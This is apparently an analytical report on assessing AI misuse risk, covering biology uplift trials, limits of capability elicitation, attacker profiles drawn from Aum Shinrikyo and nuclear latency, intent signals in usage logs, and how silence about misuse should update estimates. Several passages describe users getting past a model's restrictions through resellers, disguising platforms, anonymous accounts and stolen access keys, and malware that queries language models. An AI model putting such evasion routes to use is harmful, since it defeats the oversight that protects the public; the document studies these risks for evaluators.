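In a laboratory, the person has to carry out the advice. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube more helpful than anything else, including any single AI model, perhaps because showing someone how to keep cells sterile is easier than describing it. Novices also struggle to recognize bad advice or ask useful follow-up questions, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine.

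In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and disagreed with the many readers who took the trial as proof that hands-on skill was the main barrier. For one of the core tasks, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made the laboratory work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice about a step that people could do entirely on a computer.

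The people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway, so 41% is probably too high. Still, the reanalysis matters for prediction, because a new model can correct bad advice much more easily than it can give someone practical lab skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. They think a new trial could show more uplift.

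The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link between use and success in cell culture and did not find it. Even where the link exists, it does not by itself show that the model caused the success, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

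Professional scientists also seem to benefit less from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere, although they use it heavily, according to a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

### What a small trial can rule out

In Hong and colleagues' main result, the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is too wide to show that AI made no difference. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it, but they are hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase.

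The trial was less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people finished. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

For safety claims, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead. Researchers decide before the trial what size of uplift would be worrying, and afterwards conclude that the uplift is smaller only if the data exclude anything that large. Hong and colleagues' interval would support a claim that these models gave these novices less than the worrying amount of help if the limit were five, one of the values Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but not if it were two.

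Measurement is even harder when success is rare. If none of the 77 people with AI had finished, the true success rate could still have been nearly 4%. At that rate, any one person would probably fail, but about 4,000 out of 100,000 would succeed.

The trial was still informative. Biologists and professional forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it, and both figures were too high. In an essay published by METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, one of the trial's researchers writes that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The researcher also warns that such trials may underestimate what people can do in practice, because in the months after a model's release, users get better at working with AI and other companies build tools around the model. On the other hand, the trial supplied a working laboratory and left out other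 obstacles, such as obtaining materials.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

One success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only reflect poor elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound.

Even concluding that a model has a dangerous capability requires some inference, because evaluators test a proxy for the harmful act. By early 2025, one OpenAI model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This showed that the model could answer hard virology questions. But when Hong and colleagues gave novices access to that model and others, they saw no clear improvement in how many finished their tasks.

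For a time, benchmarks were more useful for ruling capabilities out than for confirming them. If a model cannot answer basic questions about viruses, it probably cannot guide someone through making one. A model that can answer them may still be unable to, because the task requires more than that knowledge. Models now outperform experts on most of these benchmarks, as the METR essay points out, so the tests no longer offer that reassurance. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview reached the top of many of its most objective tests, which left the company relying more on judgement.

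Barnett and Thiergart see one way that evaluators could, in principle, rule out misuse. Evaluators only have to find everything an attacker could get a model to do, not everything the model could do. If they are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses and still find none, they have good reason to think attackers will fail too.

To draw out as much of a model's dangerous ability as attackers could, evaluators need advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model that never refuses, or the ability to train it further for the dangerous task. Evaluators lose most of those advantages if the company publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. They can probably outdo amateurs, but may not be able to match a state with money and specialists. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to draw out the model's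 full ability.

Their demanding standard requires evaluators to find every route an attacker could use. A failed attempt to elicit a capability can be useful evidence even if it falls short of that standard. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain capability, and that their test would reveal an existing capability 80% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%. If the test would reveal the capability only 50% of the time, the chance falls to about 18%. A negative result is therefore more reassuring when the elicitation is better, but the quality of the elicitation is the hardest thing to estimate.

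### Safety margins

Because tests can miss capabilities, several AI companies set their warning thresholds below the level they consider dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart find such a buffer in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which explain how the companies will manage severe risks. The buffer has to cover any capabilities the evaluators failed to elicit and any progress before the next test.

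Suppose evaluators believe that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of tasks. They allow 10 points for better tools and 15 for progress between tests, so they set the alarm at 35%. That 25-point margin would cover an improvement like the one the UK AI Security Institute got from two weeks of work, but not a jump like GPT-4 Turbo's, from 5% to 71%.

A margin also depends on weaker versions of a capability appearing first, early enough for someone to notice. Barnett and Thiergart object that abilities need not arrive in that order, and that one advance could produce the warning sign and the danger together. A wider margin would help, but it would also cause more false alarms.

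Evaluators can build a safety margin into a test's threshold. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 fatal errors in the virus protocols would be notable. A model could meet that threshold while most of its users' plans still contained a fatal error, so evaluators could get a warning before the plans worked. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 fatal errors, far too many to meet the threshold.

Companies also need a margin of time. According to the METR essay, safeguards can take months to build, so a company that waits until a trial shows serious uplift won't have them ready when it does. Starting early also gives engineers time to make the safeguards block fewer legitimate scientific questions.

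### Newer models, newer tests and the missing experts

All these trials tested models that newer ones have since overtaken. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. On a widely used virology test, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 28% with help from mid-2025 models, and experts averaged 22%. Mythos Preview scored 57% by itself in April 2026. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, had still not crossed the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

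Laboratory trials cannot keep up with the release of new models. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The METR essay proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the cheaper tests that companies run on each model. It limits the proposal to releases that a company can reverse, since an open-weight model cannot be withdrawn if a trial later finds a problem. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. This could save a lot of work, but there are few past trials to draw on, and high benchmark scores have so far been a poor predictor of success in the laboratory.

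Newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to laboratory work. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them what to do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 41% of the grading criteria (95% interval 34% to 48%). The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so part of the shortfall may be a failure of elicitation. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different choice that would also have worked.

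OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. Both benchmarks test the judgement that laboratory work requires, which older question-and-answer tests mostly left out, but they can't show whether a person in the lab would do better with the model's help.

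The largest gap in the evidence is that no published trial has measured how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory. The METR essay explains that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define when the work is new, and that research so closely related to weapons needs stricter oversight.

Without such trials, it is unclear even whether experts gain more or less than novices. Experts have less to learn, but they can ask precise questions and reject bad answers. More than a dozen specialists tried Mythos Preview for Anthropic and gave it a median rating of two out of four, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Several thought it helped most in areas the user knew least about, though one cautioned that people may fail to notice mistakes outside their own field.

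Opinions about a model don't measure what anyone achieved with it. If the main benefit to experts is speed, a trial that counted only how many of them finished could miss it entirely. Such a trial would count a team as one success whether it took three years without AI or one year with it.

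## Who might use the capability, and what still stops them

Most participants in uplift trials are students or scientists who volunteer for a fixed period and work in a laboratory that someone else has equipped. A real attacker may be more patient, better funded or more reckless, or may give up quickly. An evaluator therefore needs some description of who the attackers might be before applying a trial's results to them.

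### Building an actor profile

A useful profile covers six things.

- Motive: what the actor wants, which determines the harms worth attempting. An extortionist wants to be paid, and has little use for an epidemic that nobody can call off.
- Skill: what the actor can already do, including things people learn only by practice.
- Money: how much the actor can spend, and how long it can go on spending without results.
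- Materials: the equipment, premises and supplies it has, or could get without attracting attention.
- Tolerance of risk: whether the prospect of arrest, injury or failure would stop it.
- Alternatives: what else would serve the same motive.

Skill, money and materials determine what an actor could do, while the other three help determine whether an able actor would try. Evaluators can easily forget alternatives because they are testing only one tool. Suppose a group thinks an attack with a bomb has a 60% chance of success and one with a pathogen has a 5% chance. If a model tripled the second figure to 15%, the group would probably still build the bomb. The uplift would matter much more if the group wanted something a bomb could not achieve, such as the end of civilization.

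### The remaining distance to harm

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno pictures an actor climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to cause, not how severe it is, so a harm with a low gate can still be disastrous. The rungs are the actor's expertise, money, equipment, materials, staff and authority. Most actors already have some rungs, and a model can add others.

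Suppose causing a harm requires ten steps, of which a novice can do two and a state can do nine. A model teaches both of them the same five steps, all new to the novice but only one new to the state. The novice can now do seven steps and the state can do all ten. A test of how much each learned from the model would show a larger gain for the novice, although only the state can now cause the harm.

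For a biological weapon, the picture might look roughly like this:

| Actor | Already has | A model may add | Still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Time and a computer | Explanations, plans, answers to questions | Materials, a laboratory, practical skill |
| Trained expert | Practical skill in one field | Knowledge of neighbouring fields | Materials, colleagues, a way to cause harm at scale |
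| Well-equipped organization | Staff, money, a laboratory | Specialist advice, speed | Whatever its own staff cannot do or obtain |
| State programme | Nearly everything | Speed, help with the hardest problems | Sometimes only a decision to proceed |

Help with one step toward an attack does not replace the other steps. For example, a perfect explanation of uranium enrichment does not supply any uranium. Musheno therefore expects AI to change cyberattacks soonest, since an attacker can carry out a whole operation online. He also describes a biology project in which researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of them and got 16 that worked. The work also required expert biologists, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, so the same software would have been of little use to a novice.

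Anthropic found that a cell in northern Yemen was working on guided rockets and missiles, using Claude in place of human software engineers. The cell already had hardware and relevant expertise, and most of what it lacked was software. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon.

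The ladder simplifies by treating a harm as either feasible or not, whereas a real attempt has some chance of success, which may be small. It also leaves out motive, and an actor who has everything needed to cause the harm may not want to.

### States that could build a bomb and did not

The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is producing the material for it, which requires a plant that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach counted 241 such plants built between 1939 and 2012, in 31 countries. Only ten of those countries acquired nuclear weapons. Political scientists call the ability to build them nuclear latency.

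The number of latent states depends on how researchers define latency. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted any country with a single working plant, even a small laboratory one. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports finer categories from a later book by Fuhrmann, in which 13 countries reached partial latency, ten reached full latency but stopped there, and another ten built weapons.

Earlier researchers had estimated nuclear latency from general signs of scientific and industrial capacity. One such index gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela the highest possible score for 2001, although none of them could make the material for a bomb. They had research reactors, which the index counted as evidence that they could. An evaluator who infers weapons ability from a model's general knowledge of biology risks the same mistake.

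Some of the 21 countries that never built nuclear weapons had been interested in them. Of the 31 countries in the dataset, 22 built plants at least partly for military purposes, so at least 12 went that far without ending up with a bomb. Some changed their minds, while others met resistance, as Iraq did when Israel bombed one of its nuclear sites in 1981.

A state may also keep open the option of building nuclear weapons because the option itself is useful. NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of a talk by Fuhrmann, gives the example of Japan, which has signalled that it could begin producing nuclear weapons soon after a North Korean missile landed on its soil. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that states with latent nuclear capability were nearly 40% less likely than otherwise similar states to become targets in military disputes, though they caution that this is a correlation. Intent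 in a case like Japan's depends on events, so an analyst who recorded it as zero would be right only until the triggering event occurred.

The proportion of countries that chose not to build nuclear weapons is weak evidence of how many individuals would show similar restraint. Governments risk losing allies, failing inspections and being bombed by an enemy, while someone with an anonymous account and a downloaded model has much less to fear. But the nuclear record shows that capability alone can be a poor predictor of what an actor will do, even when the capability is decades old and the weapon is the most powerful ever made.

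### A group that wanted to and could not

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital. It had earlier spent years trying to make biological weapons, which never harmed anyone as far as investigators know. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed former members, some of them on death row. In *オウム真理教*, the Japanese edition of their study, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) describe a group whose profile would have alarmed analysts.

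The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, had predicted an apocalypse and decided to hasten it. The cult had millions of dollars to spend on weapons, even after spending about $7 million on a 1990 parliamentary election campaign in which Asahara won 1,783 votes. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a physician. Frequent accidents did not discourage the cult.

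In 1990, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo brewed a liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison. Danzig and colleagues estimate that they may have made about 450 tonnes. They sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament, and nobody appears to have fallen ill. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Another recalled finding that the brew contained the bacteria used in Japan to ferment soybeans. In 1993 the cult sprayed a vaccine strain of anthrax bacteria. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

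In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed because it never had a harmful strain of either organism. He adds that it would probably have failed even with one, because it was also bad at growing bacteria and spreading them. When a group has several independent weaknesses, fixing only one achieves little. If an attack has five steps and the group has a 50% chance of getting through each, its overall chance of success is about 3%. Making one step certain raises that only to 6%, but improving every step to 90% raises it to 59%. A model that gave moderate help throughout a project could therefore be more dangerous than one that completely solved a single problem.

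The cult's organization made its technical problems worse. A small leadership group did most of the important work, which kept it secret but cut the programme off from people with the skills it lacked. The hierarchy could supply money and staff quickly, but it gave control to people poorly placed to judge the science. Bleek attributes the failure as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that another group might make fewer mistakes.

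Aum Shinrikyo did better with chemical weapons than with biological ones. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explained that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Even so, the cult made its sarin in a laboratory and never got its purpose-built factory to work. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a physician in the cult, told Danzig's team that the cult would have achieved mass production within a few more years. He may have been wrong, but the cult had already persisted through several failures, so its record up to 1994 would have been a poor reason to feel safe.

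### Skill that is hard to write down

The hands-on feel that Danzig mentioned is a form of tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, and a recipe that says "knead until smooth" conveys only part of that skill. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that such intangible factors held back small programmes, including Aum's and South Africa's, in the same way as large ones.

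Ouagrham-Gormley developed the argument in a 2015 book with the same title, which draws on interviews with veterans of the American and Soviet programmes. She finds that making biological weapons is slow and expensive, and rarely produces the expected results however much a programme spends. Policymakers often assume that a sufficiently motivated state or terrorist group could do it easily and cheaply. If she is right, an analyst who estimates capability from a programme's budget and equipment will usually overestimate it.

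Secrecy especially hinders a programme that relies on tacit knowledge, because people pass on practical skill mainly by working together, and a secret programme has to restrict who works with whom. It cannot easily recruit a specialist or ask a rival laboratory why an experiment keeps failing. Each precaution against discovery can therefore make the programme less competent. Aum faced this dilemma, and Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face it too.

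### What AI changes

An AI model could ease the dilemma by letting a secret group get advice without recruiting anyone. Aum's virologist could have described his results to a model and asked what had gone wrong without revealing the project to another scientist. If the model runs on a company's servers, however, the company may keep a record of the conversation, which could also expose the group. Running an open-weight model on the group's own computers avoids that risk.

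It is less clear how far a model can replace tacit knowledge. Some practical knowledge is unwritten only because nobody has needed to write it down, and some is scattered across reports that a beginner would never find. A model can supply some of this, particularly if the user can show it a photograph of the problem. Other skills depend on hands and eyes, but the reanalysis of the largest laboratory trial suggests that, for novices, these skills may be a smaller part of the obstacle than they first seemed.

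Musheno cites a 2025 paper in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI could reduce the need for tacit knowledge in nuclear programmes, but mainly for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors. AI could also help such a state work with fewer visible facilities, leaving inspectors less to find. Analysts would then have less warning, since they have relied on nuclear programmes being large and slow.

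A model can do less about bad management, because advice is useful only if the people in charge listen to it, and Asahara's followers had learned not to contradict him. Nakagawa tested the botulinum brew on thousands of mice. Some died, but they showed no sign of poisoning, so he was unsure whether the brew worked. Nakagawa might have learned from a model that it did not, but the model could not have made Asahara accept the answer. It might also have mistakenly encouraged Nakagawa.

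AI therefore seems likely to weaken some obstacles more than others. It helps most with the shortage of explicit knowledge and may make secrecy less of a hindrance. It helps less with practical skill and poor leadership, and hardly at all with obtaining materials. Future models that control laboratory equipment could help more with practical skill, but only for people who have the equipment.

### Technical skill as a warning sign

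Hackers face few physical obstacles, so their use of AI is a better test of whether skill still separates dangerous actors from the rest. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

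Multiplying, as Singer did, would have given a zero to anyone without clear intent, even an inexperienced user who had got a coding tool to produce a self-spreading attack program. The disadvantage of adding is that the total measures how much attention a case deserves, not whether an attack will succeed.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. Differences in skill therefore account for only about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an actor used had a similar correlation, at 0.27. What actors used AI for was more revealing. The 54 who used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

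The state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk actors. It stood out because it built software that let the model link the stages of an attack and carry them out largely by itself. Guru and colleagues expect this kind of orchestration to become the main difference between dangerous actors and the rest. Building the software took skill at first, but others can now download similar tools.

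The share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

The weak correlation may also be partly due to how accounts entered the study. Suppose Anthropic notices users who either seem highly skilled or ask for something plainly dangerous. An unskilled user will then appear in the data only if the request was dangerous, while a skilled one may appear for something minor. Skill and danger would therefore look less related among the banned accounts than they are among attackers in general. The most skilled attackers may also have avoided detection. The study is good evidence that a company should not dismiss the threat from a user who lacks skill, but weaker evidence that skill no longer matters.

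### What a developer can see of intent

A company that runs its own models can see what people ask them, which gives it evidence about users' motives that no capability test can provide. For example, all five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved signs of concealment.

The chikungunya application reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised where their requests came from. After Anthropic banned the accounts involved, the platform's developer began using more permissive models for the biology questions that Claude would refuse. A second researcher, who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, used an anonymous email address and exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models. A third used Claude through a reseller with more than a dozen customers and had it draft an entire grant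 application on poxviruses in about an hour. A fourth built a catalogue of animal venoms for drug discovery. A fifth, who was redesigning toxins for a national research programme, told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports.

Anthropic writes of these scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Several of them were in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services, so they had to disguise their location whatever their purpose.

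Concealment is stronger evidence of bad intent when fewer innocent users do it. Suppose that one in 100 scientists doing such research is working on a weapon, and that 90% of those conceal who they are. If only 2% of the others do so, a scientist who conceals their identity has about a 31% chance of working on a weapon. If 60% of the others do so because the company does not serve their country, the chance is only about 1.5%. Blocking whole countries may keep out some dangerous users, but it also makes concealment a less useful sign of intent. A regional block gives scientists less reason to ask that a toxin's identity be kept vague, though they might also do this to protect unpublished work or comply with an employer's rules.

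Some users may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Even a long, honest interview with one of them could have misled an investigator, because the intent belonged to the people running the programme. By contrast, Anthropic treats an openly stated wish to cause harm as a sign that the user is probably not very sophisticated.

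Context can help more than the wording of a request. The chikungunya application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute, which was one reason Anthropic investigated further. Even a military setting is ambiguous, since armies also develop vaccines. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

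Anthropic concludes that automated filters cannot reliably identify intent in advanced biology, and that it should offer its most powerful biological capabilities only to verified users. Verification checks who someone is and where they work, which are easier to establish than what they intend. It would keep out an anonymous novice but do less to stop a trusted scientist who turned to harm or a legitimate institute with a secret programme.

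### Assuming that others think alike

When analysts lack evidence about an adversary's motives, they are tempted to assume that the adversary reasons as they do. Intelligence analysts call this habit mirror-imaging. In May 1998, India surprised the United States by testing nuclear weapons, although its new governing party had campaigned on a promise to make India a nuclear power. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who reviewed the failure for the CIA, found that American officials had assumed the party would act as they would have.

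Aum would have confounded an analyst who assumed it would plan sensibly. After the first failure, a sensible planner might have abandoned biological weapons or hired someone who knew how to grow bacteria. The cult dismantled its weapons facilities in 1990, fearing a police raid, then returned to biology in 1992 and failed again. Danzig and colleagues found its intentions and abilities hard to reconstruct even with hindsight and the help of former members. They think a correct assessment at the time would have been far more difficult.

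Asahara may also have assumed that his enemies thought as he did. Bleek reports that after his group's repeated failures, he decided American officials had deliberately exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time. The officials were probably just worried, but Asahara was used to plots and deception and apparently expected them from Washington.

Mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do, can make a threat look smaller or larger than it is. An evaluator who would never spend years on a biological weapon that might not work when bombs are available may dismiss anyone who would. An evaluator whose job is finding clever ways to misuse a model may expect criminals to be equally inventive, when most of them want something simple that works. AI evaluators rarely have a particular adversary to study, so much of an actor profile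 can end up reflecting how its author thinks. As a precaution, evaluators can mark which of the profile's six entries rest on evidence about comparable actors and which rest on their own idea of what would be reasonable.

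## What the absence of observed misuse shows

Profiles of likely attackers rest partly on guesswork, but for the gravest harms evaluators usually have no recorded misuse to rely on instead. Suppose a company has sold access to a model for six months. Its tests suggest that the model could help with a serious attack, but nobody has reported one. An evaluator could reasonably worry somewhat less than on release day. How much less depends on how many attempts the evaluator would have expected by now, and how many of those someone would have noticed.

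### Five explanations for the same silence

An evaluator who finds no reports of misuse has at least five explanations to consider.

- The capability fails in practice: the model does well on tests, but what it produces doesn't work on a real target. On October 21, 2026, programmers fixed two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on. Hundreds of supposed exploits, programs for attacking through those flaws, appeared within days, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Most of them did not work, and AI had probably written them.
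- Nobody wants it: the people who could use the capability have an easier way to get what they want. Attackers mostly still go after known flaws that their victims have not fixed, as a Google analyst explains in Matthews (2026), *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*.
- Safeguards or restricted access block it: the model refuses, or the company gives it only to selected organizations.
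- It is too early: attackers need time to hear about a model, learn to use it and build tools around it.
- Misuse has happened unseen: the victim never noticed, or noticed the attack but not the AI behind it, or kept quiet.

All five explanations would lead to the same absence of observed misuse. If an evaluator initially gives each a 20% probability, and each makes a year without observed misuse certain, each is still at 20% after such a year. Several can also be true together. For example, safeguards might stop most attackers while the few who get past them go undetected.

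It matters which explanation is right, because each implies a different future. If the capability fails in practice, the next model may be dangerous. If nobody wants to misuse it, a new grievance or a new way to make money may give someone a reason. If restricted access has prevented misuse, it could begin as soon as someone steals the model or a competitor releases an equally good one without restrictions. If it is too early, misuse could begin without any other change, and if misuse has gone unseen, people are already being harmed.

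If people were misusing the capability often and visibly, someone should have reported it by now, so the lack of reports is evidence against misuse of that kind.

### How far silence should move an estimate

Call a capability usable if people who try to do the harm with it can succeed. If it is usable, and attempts come independently at a steady average rate, then

chance of observing nothing = exp(−attempt rate × detection chance × time)

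Multiplying the three terms gives the expected number of detected attempts. If that number is x, the chance of detecting none is exp(−x). Suppose the capability is usable, people would attempt misuse twice a year, half of the attempts would be detected and reported, and half a year has passed. The expected number is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the chance of no reports is about 61%. If the capability is not usable, there is no successful misuse to observe, so the chance of no reports is 100%.

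Now suppose that test results had persuaded the evaluator that there was a 30% chance that the capability was usable. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how likely it made the evidence:

(0.30 × 0.61) ÷ (0.30 × 0.61 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.21

Six months without observed misuse lowers the estimate from 30% to about 21%. If people detect only 5% of attempts, the chance of observing no misuse rises to 95%, and the estimate falls only to about 29%. All rows below start from 30%.

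| Attempts a year | Share detected | Length of silence | Chance of silence if usable | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 6 months | 61% | 21% |
| 2 | 5% | 6 months | 95% | 29% |
| 20 | 5% | 6 months | 61% | 21% |
| 2 | 50% | 2 years | 14% | 5% |
| 0.02 (access closed) | 50% | 6 months | 99.5% | 30% |

When a company closes access to a model, attempts at misuse fall almost to zero, so an evaluator learns almost nothing from seeing none, however good the monitoring is. The absence of observed misuse is more informative for common crimes. Seeing none when a detector catches only 5% of 20 attempts a year shifts the estimate about as much as seeing none when it catches half of 2, because in both cases it would catch one a year on average. This is one reason a lack of reported cybercrime is more reassuring than a lack of reported attempts to make a pathogen, which few people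 would ever try.

When detection is poor, the absence of observed misuse also lowers the estimate very slowly. With two attempts a year, the estimate takes about two years to fall from 30% to 5% if people detect half of the attempts, but about 21 years if they detect one in 20, which is longer than the model is likely to be in use.

A 5% chance of detection could be realistic, because a case must pass through several steps before the public hears about it. If investigators notice 80% of attacks, recognize AI's part in a quarter of those, and publish a quarter of the ones they recognize, the public learns of 5%. Stolen access keys can make AI's part harder to recognize. Anthropic describes a hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners.

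Reporting delays shorten the period in which a lack of reports counts as evidence. If people who discover misuse usually take five months to publish, a model released six months ago has had only one month in which misuse could have become public. In the example with 50% detection, the estimate then falls to 28% instead of 21%.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but criminals copy each other, which can make attempts cluster. A hacking group called TeamPCP released some of its malicious software publicly, and Google expects imitators, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. A silent period is weaker evidence when attempts cluster. Suppose attempts average two a year but come in bursts of ten, once every five years. The chance of a silent half-year is then about 90% instead of 61%, and the estimate falls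 only to 28%.

Nobody knows the detection chance exactly, which limits how much even a long period without a detected attempt can show. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that people detect 50% or 5% of attempts. After five years without a detection, at two attempts a year, the estimate is about 12%. It would be 0.3% if the evaluator were sure of the 50% figure. The estimates differ because a long period without a detection is also evidence that detection is poor.

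This calculation understates what companies can learn from their own records, which may show failed attempts at misuse. A failed attempt is evidence of intent even when the capability turns out to be useless, and outsiders who read only about successes don't have that evidence.

### The rule of three

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. This bound is the probability p at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no events in n trials. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For instance, if 100 independent attempts at a task have all failed, the true success rate could still be about 3%.

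The same reasoning works for attempts over time. Finding no cases is compatible with an average of up to three detected cases over the period, so the upper bound on the attempt rate is 3 ÷ (detection chance × time). After half a year with no detected cases, there could be as many as 12 attempts a year if the detection chance is 50%, or 120 if it is 5%. Someone who had guessed two attempts a year would have no reason to revise that guess at either detection rate.

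The rule helps correct the assumption that no observed misuse means no chance of misuse, but it depends on the next trial being like the earlier ones. After 1,000 days without observed misuse, the bound on the daily chance of misuse is 0.3%, which is a fair description of those days. But if the company releases a better model on day 1,001, or someone publishes a free tool that lets the existing model carry out break-ins automatically, the earlier days were trials of a different system. Because new models are released often, AI evaluators have few long runs of comparable trials.

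The event also has to be possible in each trial. Suppose a company reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no misuse. The upper bound on the rate of misuse is three in 10,000, but it applies to conversations in general. If the company handles a hundred million conversations a week, up to 30,000 of them could still be malicious. Reviewers might also have missed misuse in the sample, since attackers split their work into requests that each look harmless.

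### How the silence ended in cybersecurity

Hacking is the best field for checking this reasoning, because misuse has now been observed there. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and investigates break-ins, has published a series of reports on how hackers use AI. In January 2025, it found that they were using Google's Gemini model mainly to do their existing work faster.

That had changed by November 5, 2025, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* listed five families of malicious software with new AI features, three of which had been used in real operations. In June, a group backed by the Russian government had attacked Ukrainian targets with a program that posed as an image generator. While running, the program got commands for collecting documents from a language model and executed them. Google had not previously seen malicious software query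 a language model in a live operation. Another program, also found in June, was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code to avoid antivirus software, but it was unfinished and could not yet break into anything.

The next edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on February 12, 2026, was fairly reassuring. Google had not seen government hackers achieve any breakthrough that would fundamentally change the threat. It had found a tool advertised as creating autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves, but no evidence of such capabilities in use. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a largely autonomous campaign on its own platform. Google may have meant only the advertised tool. If it meant autonomous agents in general, Anthropic had already reported a case of what Google had not seen.

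On May 11, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. The exploit let an intruder who already had a valid password get past the second login check on a popular administration tool. Criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have stopped them before they could.

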